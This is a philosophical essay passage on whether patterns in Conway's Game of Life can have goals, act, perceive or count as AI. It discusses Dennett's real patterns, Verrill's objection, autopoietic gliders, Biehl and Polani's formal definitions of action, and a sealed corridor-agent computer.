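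People can read almost anything into a complicated pattern, so Dennett tests whether a reading is real by asking if it gives a shorter description of the data. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, except that nine dots in the picture are wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Ten bits can identify any one dot, so listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits, plus a short statement of the rule. The stripes are real because this shorter description exists, whether or not anyone finds it. Naming the picture "A" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long. The time limit on encoders and decoders blocks a similar trick in the definition of computing.

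By this test, the chess player is a real pattern in the grid. Dennett has therefore shown that things that run under a simple deterministic rule can have goals, at least if having a goal means that others can best predict what you do by assuming you have it. Turing universality is enough for this argument, which requires only one working chess machine on a clean grid.

It isn't enough for much more. Dennett notes that debris could drift in and break the machine before the game ends. In a field full of debris, predictions that the machine will make good chess moves would soon start to fail. Dennett illustrates the intentional stance among people with the prediction that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them. The stance doesn't predict that the chess machine will avoid a stray glider, because its program has no information about gliders other than the ones that encode its game. To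 predict what will happen, an observer has to go back to the design stance or the physical stance.

Playing against itself also protects the machine from an opponent's mistakes. An opponent in Life who sent a move in the wrong lane might corrupt the machine's memory, whereas a human player whose opponent knocks over a bishop can put it back and carry on.

Dennett accepts that his test may not give a single answer. Two observers could interpret one device as two different Turing machines, agree about everything it will do, but disagree about which of its actions are errors. In his view, there is then no fact about which machine it really is. Observers of a pattern in Life could similarly disagree about its goals, with one treating its behaviour as a failed attempt at one thing and another as a successful attempt at something else.

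### The objection that there are only cells

Robert Verrill, a Dominican friar with a background in mathematics, draws the opposite lesson in the Mind Matters article *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* He agrees that if an ordinary computer could have cognitive states, then so could a pattern in Life. But he thinks it is obvious that nothing in Life could have them, and concludes that no ordinary computer could either.

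Verrill supports this by looking for something in Life that might have a cognitive state. A single cell can have 256 arrangements of live and dead neighbours, but it responds to only three kinds: exactly two live, exactly three live, and everything else. That is far too little for cognition. Verrill also sees no reason to treat a large group of cells as something beyond the cells themselves. The states of the individual cells already explain everything that happens, so by Occam's razor we shouldn't add anything to them.

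Dennett would probably reply that the chess player is a regularity in what the cells do, not something added to them, and that the cells have this regularity whether or not anyone's list of what exists includes chess players. He also argues that such regularities can be causes. His example is a restaurant sign offering a free lunch, which would presumably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The meaning of the sign predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. We could test the chess machine in the same way by changing the stored position so that Black's queen is undefended, and White would probably take it. The same change would have the same effect in a machine with a completely different layout of cells, and we couldn't tell from a list of cell states what the two cases have in common.

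Verrill's use of Occam's razor also seems to prove too much, because it would rule out human beliefs as well if the physics of atoms accounts for everything a person does. Dennett points out that the intentional stance saves no more work in Life than in our own world, where we can easily predict that someone will duck but have no hope of tracing the photons and neurotransmitters. Verrill needs some other difference between people and the machine to justify attributing beliefs only to people. He thinks cognition involves much more than responding to one's surroundings, but his argument about cells doesn't show what else it involves.

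I don't think this reply would satisfy everyone, and it shouldn't be expected to.

Dennett counts beliefs as real only to the extent that attributing them lets us predict behaviour. He had already noted in *True Believers* (1981) that attributing beliefs to computers or robots is open to dispute. Someone who thinks a mind needs more than predictable behaviour can accept every prediction about the chess machine and still deny that it thinks.

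Verrill grants, for the sake of argument, that a thing with cognitive states must at least change its internal state in response to its environment. This condition counts against the chess machine even without Occam's razor, because a machine that plays itself responds to nothing outside itself. However, White does respond to Black, so whether the chess player meets the condition depends on whether its environment is the chessboard or the grid.

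### AI as a small pattern with large effects

The smiley-face problem is part of a broader argument about AI that begins with universality. Universality makes an AI in Life conceivable, but the AI would also need parts that perceive and act, and it would have to move and grow. If it moved as Gemini does, it would have to keep perceiving and thinking while it rebuilt itself.

If such a machine could draw the face, one part in $10^{20}$ of the grid would determine what the rest looked like. Hardly any patterns have this kind of influence. A glider gun doesn't, and neither does a chair in our world. The *AI hypothesis* is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than the one it started in must do so through recognisably AI-like perception, thought and action. The hypothesis covers only patterns that could produce any simple shape their designer chose. This excludes mere explosions,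 such as Wainwright's collapsing array of blocks, which changes an unlimited area but couldn't be used to draw a face.

The target has to be simple and approximate because most exact targets can't be produced. The designer's corner contains $10^{40}$ cells and so has $2^{10^{40}}$ possible settings, while the whole grid has $2^{10^{60}}$ possible states. For given contents of the random region, each setting of the corner leads to only one final state, so nearly all final states are impossible. No pattern in the corner can succeed against every random region. Suppose the region is empty except for a copy of the designer's corner, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner of the grid. The grid then looks the same upside down, and Life's rule preserves this symmetry. A smiley face doesn't look the same upside down, so the grid can never show one.

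A related proposal is to define an AI as a pattern that starts small and largely determines the eventual state of a much larger region. The usual measures of intelligence concern how a system turns observations into actions, but a pattern in Life may have no definite channels for either. Its influence on a region is still well defined, although it may be very hard to predict. By this definition, trees, bacteria and humans are more like a powerful AI than an armchair is, because they start small and can reshape much more than themselves.

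If an AI is defined as a pattern with this kind of influence, then the hypothesis is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how such patterns work. It is interesting only if we can recognise perception and thought independently of influence. The definition must also specify what kind of surroundings the pattern has. On a grid of dead cells, a construction arm with a fixed recipe could draw the face, and few people would call that an AI.

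### Doing the job without intelligence

One objection to the AI hypothesis is that a fixed routine might be enough even in random surroundings. The ash is statistically much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part of it should work on the rest. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but the designer could do this in advance and build the result into the pattern. Similarly, engineers can design a rocket that hits its target without understanding ballistics itself.

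A defender of the hypothesis could point out that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly on the largest scales, yet it is hard to imagine a small, unintelligent device rearranging the cosmos. The usual answer is that our universe is very uneven on smaller scales, with stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with such different things. Ash has much less variety. An AI in our world may also have to discover how its surroundings work, whereas the designer of a Life pattern already knows the rule and how the random cells were chosen.

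The trials on ash partly support the objection, since the gliders that cut paths followed a fixed schedule. But a machine that had to clear the whole grid would need some perception to notice when clearing had failed and try again. A routine with a few checks and retries seems closer to a thermostat than to an AI. It is unclear where "recognisably AI-like" begins, and almost any result could fit the hypothesis if its defenders defined the term loosely enough.

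If intelligent patterns somehow developed in the random region, the designer's pattern would have to outdo them. It might do so through a narrow advantage, such as a salvo that the designer found by brute-force search and that is especially good at breaking through walls. The pattern could therefore win even if it were worse than its rivals at everything except fighting.

A second objection is that running an AI and reshaping a random world are different abilities. A world needs only stable circuits to run an AI, but it must also allow the AI to observe and manipulate what it finds if the AI is to reshape anything. An AI behind Salo and Törmä's ring could run for a long time without affecting any cell outside it, and a clearing routine might transform the grid without any intelligence.

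Influence is a strange definition of AI because a sealed computer would fail it, however clever its program, while the same program would pass if someone attached it to a successful clearing machine. The best case for counting the sealed computer is that its program might start small and take over a simulated world, such as a grid of metapixels. But if influence over a simulated world is enough, the definition no longer picks out patterns that affect the rest of the real grid, which was its purpose.

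### What a glider needs to survive

Influence is a relation between a pattern and its surroundings over a very long time. Researchers who study living systems often start with a more immediate relation, whether the pattern can continue to exist where it is. Artificial life researchers usually set the limits of survival from outside, for instance by declaring a model cell dead when an essential chemical runs low. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul instead derive a glider's limits from the glider itself.

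The glider can be broken down into 352 processes, each of which turns one cell on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off. The results of some processes set up the conditions for others in the next generation, which gives 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two processes don't lead to any others, because they involve cells that the glider leaves behind. The other 320 form a closed network, continually producing the conditions for one another. This makes the glider autopoietic in the sense that Beer began to explore in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*.

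Beer and colleagues use this network to work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They consider a region of 78 cells that contains the glider, the cells next to it, and the cells around those. Of all the arrangements with a glider in the middle, only about one in 786 still has a glider a generation later. The surviving glider may have changed direction. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats the glider's different reactions to different surroundings as a basic form of knowledge.

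The glider can't detect the limits of its own survival. The cells next to it affect what it does, but its survival also depends on cells further out that it can't sense. Some theorists think an adaptive agent must be able to tell whether it is approaching those limits. Beer and colleagues note that an agent can manage without this ability if it can sense something that usually accompanies danger, although its behaviour may then be more fragile.

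Their result also depends on how they define survival. They treat any disruption of the network as the end of the glider, even if a glider re-forms immediately afterwards. By the same standard, an eater would presumably die every time it absorbed a glider and recovered. A more lenient standard would give different limits, but resilience seems to be uncommon either way. *Resilient Life* (2020) reports tests in which researchers disturbed many autopoietic patterns in Life and found that few were resilient, though certain structural features helped.

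A sealed computer could count as an autopoietic individual, since its guns, streams and memory help keep each other going. But that individual would be the machine, not the agent program running on it. The corridor agent's decisions do nothing to maintain the blocks that store them, and the machine would last just as well if it ran a program that added numbers. Being autopoietic can't be enough for agency, because a glider is autopoietic but has nowhere to store an agent program.

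### Action and perception under a fixed rule

The rule and the starting pattern determine every event in Life, so it isn't obvious how anything in it can act. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action in a way that still works under these conditions. They define an entity as a fixed pattern across space and time, so a glider's entire path is one entity. To apply their definition of action, someone must first choose which patterns count as entities, using a separate criterion such as Beer's closed networks.

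An entity's past and future are already fixed, so Biehl and Polani compare it with others that could have been in its place. Let $x$ be an entity that occupies the cells $A_t$ at time $t$, and let $y$ be another that occupies $B_t$ in a different possible history. Write $V_t$ for all the cells at time $t$. Then $x$ performs an action at time $t$ if there is some $y$ such that

$$A_t = B_t, \qquad x_{V_t \setminus A_t} = y_{V_t \setminus A_t}, \qquad x_{A_{t+1}} \neq y_{B_{t+1}}.$$

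The two entities occupy the same cells in identical surroundings but differ at the next step. No one could have predicted from the surroundings which of the two would occur. Biehl and Polani think this captures why we call some events actions but not others. We can predict a sunrise, but the mechanisms behind a person's behaviour are mostly hidden from us.

This definition of action is easy to satisfy. A blinker in a three-by-three square on an otherwise dead grid can be horizontal or vertical. The surroundings are the same either way, but the next states differ, so if both versions are on the list of entities, a blinker acts in every generation. Biehl and Polani don't claim that everything that acts is an agent, since they also require an agent to perceive and have goals. They leave a definition of goals to future work.

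On their account, a perception is a group of surroundings that all have the same effect on an entity. These groups are much like those Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands use, except that the effect can be probabilistic. They include only surroundings in which some entity with the same past continues to exist. Anything that affects the entity counts, with no separate category for sense organs. Biehl (2017) develops both definitions at greater length in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*.

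Applied to a sealed computer, the two definitions give different results. The computer acts, because another computer with different data could occupy the same cells in the same surroundings and do something else next. In fact it does very well on a related measure of independence,

$$H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t),$$

which is the uncertainty about an agent's next state $M_{t+1}$ for someone who knows the present state $E_t$ of its environment. If the computer could be in any of eight equally likely states next, and the surroundings give no clue which, the uncertainty is three bits. But the computer perceives nothing useful. Suppose that only intact computers are on the list of entities, and that anything that reaches the computer breaks it. All the surroundings in which it continues then have the same effect on it, so there is only one possible perception. If damaged computers are also on the list,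 being hit by a glider becomes a perception. The answer therefore depends partly on which patterns someone has chosen to count as entities.

### Drawing the boundary inside the machine

The strongest argument that a sealed computer is an agent, or at least contains one, is that the boundary between agent and environment doesn't have to be the edge of the machine. In the corridor example, we can treat the instructions for $\pi$ as the agent and the counter $e$ as its environment. The counter can hold any number, but every number above zero has the same effect on the agent over one cycle of the program. The agent therefore has two perceptions, "food ahead" and "food here", as its designer intended. It also acts, since a different program could have stopped in the same situation.

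The corridor agent even has a goal by one common standard, which requires a system to reach the same result from many starting points and after various disturbances. An eater in Life meets this standard when it recovers from a collision with a glider. A glider doesn't meet it, because it doesn't return to its old course after being deflected. If someone increased $e$ halfway through the run, the corridor agent would walk further and still reach the food. Anyone who thinks agency is a relation to surroundings can therefore accept it as an agent, with the corridor as its surroundings. Dennett could accept it too, because "it is going to the food" is by far the shortest way to predict its behavior.

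The strongest objection is that these surroundings can affect the agent only in ways the designer wrote into the program. Every value of $e$ produces one of two valid observations, and no value can damage the agent or present it with a situation that $\pi$ doesn't cover. The boundary between the agent and the corridor exists only as long as the machine works, and the agent does nothing to preserve it. Beer and colleagues hold that it makes sense to talk about a system's goals or behaviour only while the system continues to exist as a distinct individual. By that standard, the corridor agent's most important relation is to the cells around the machine, which it can neither perceive nor act on.
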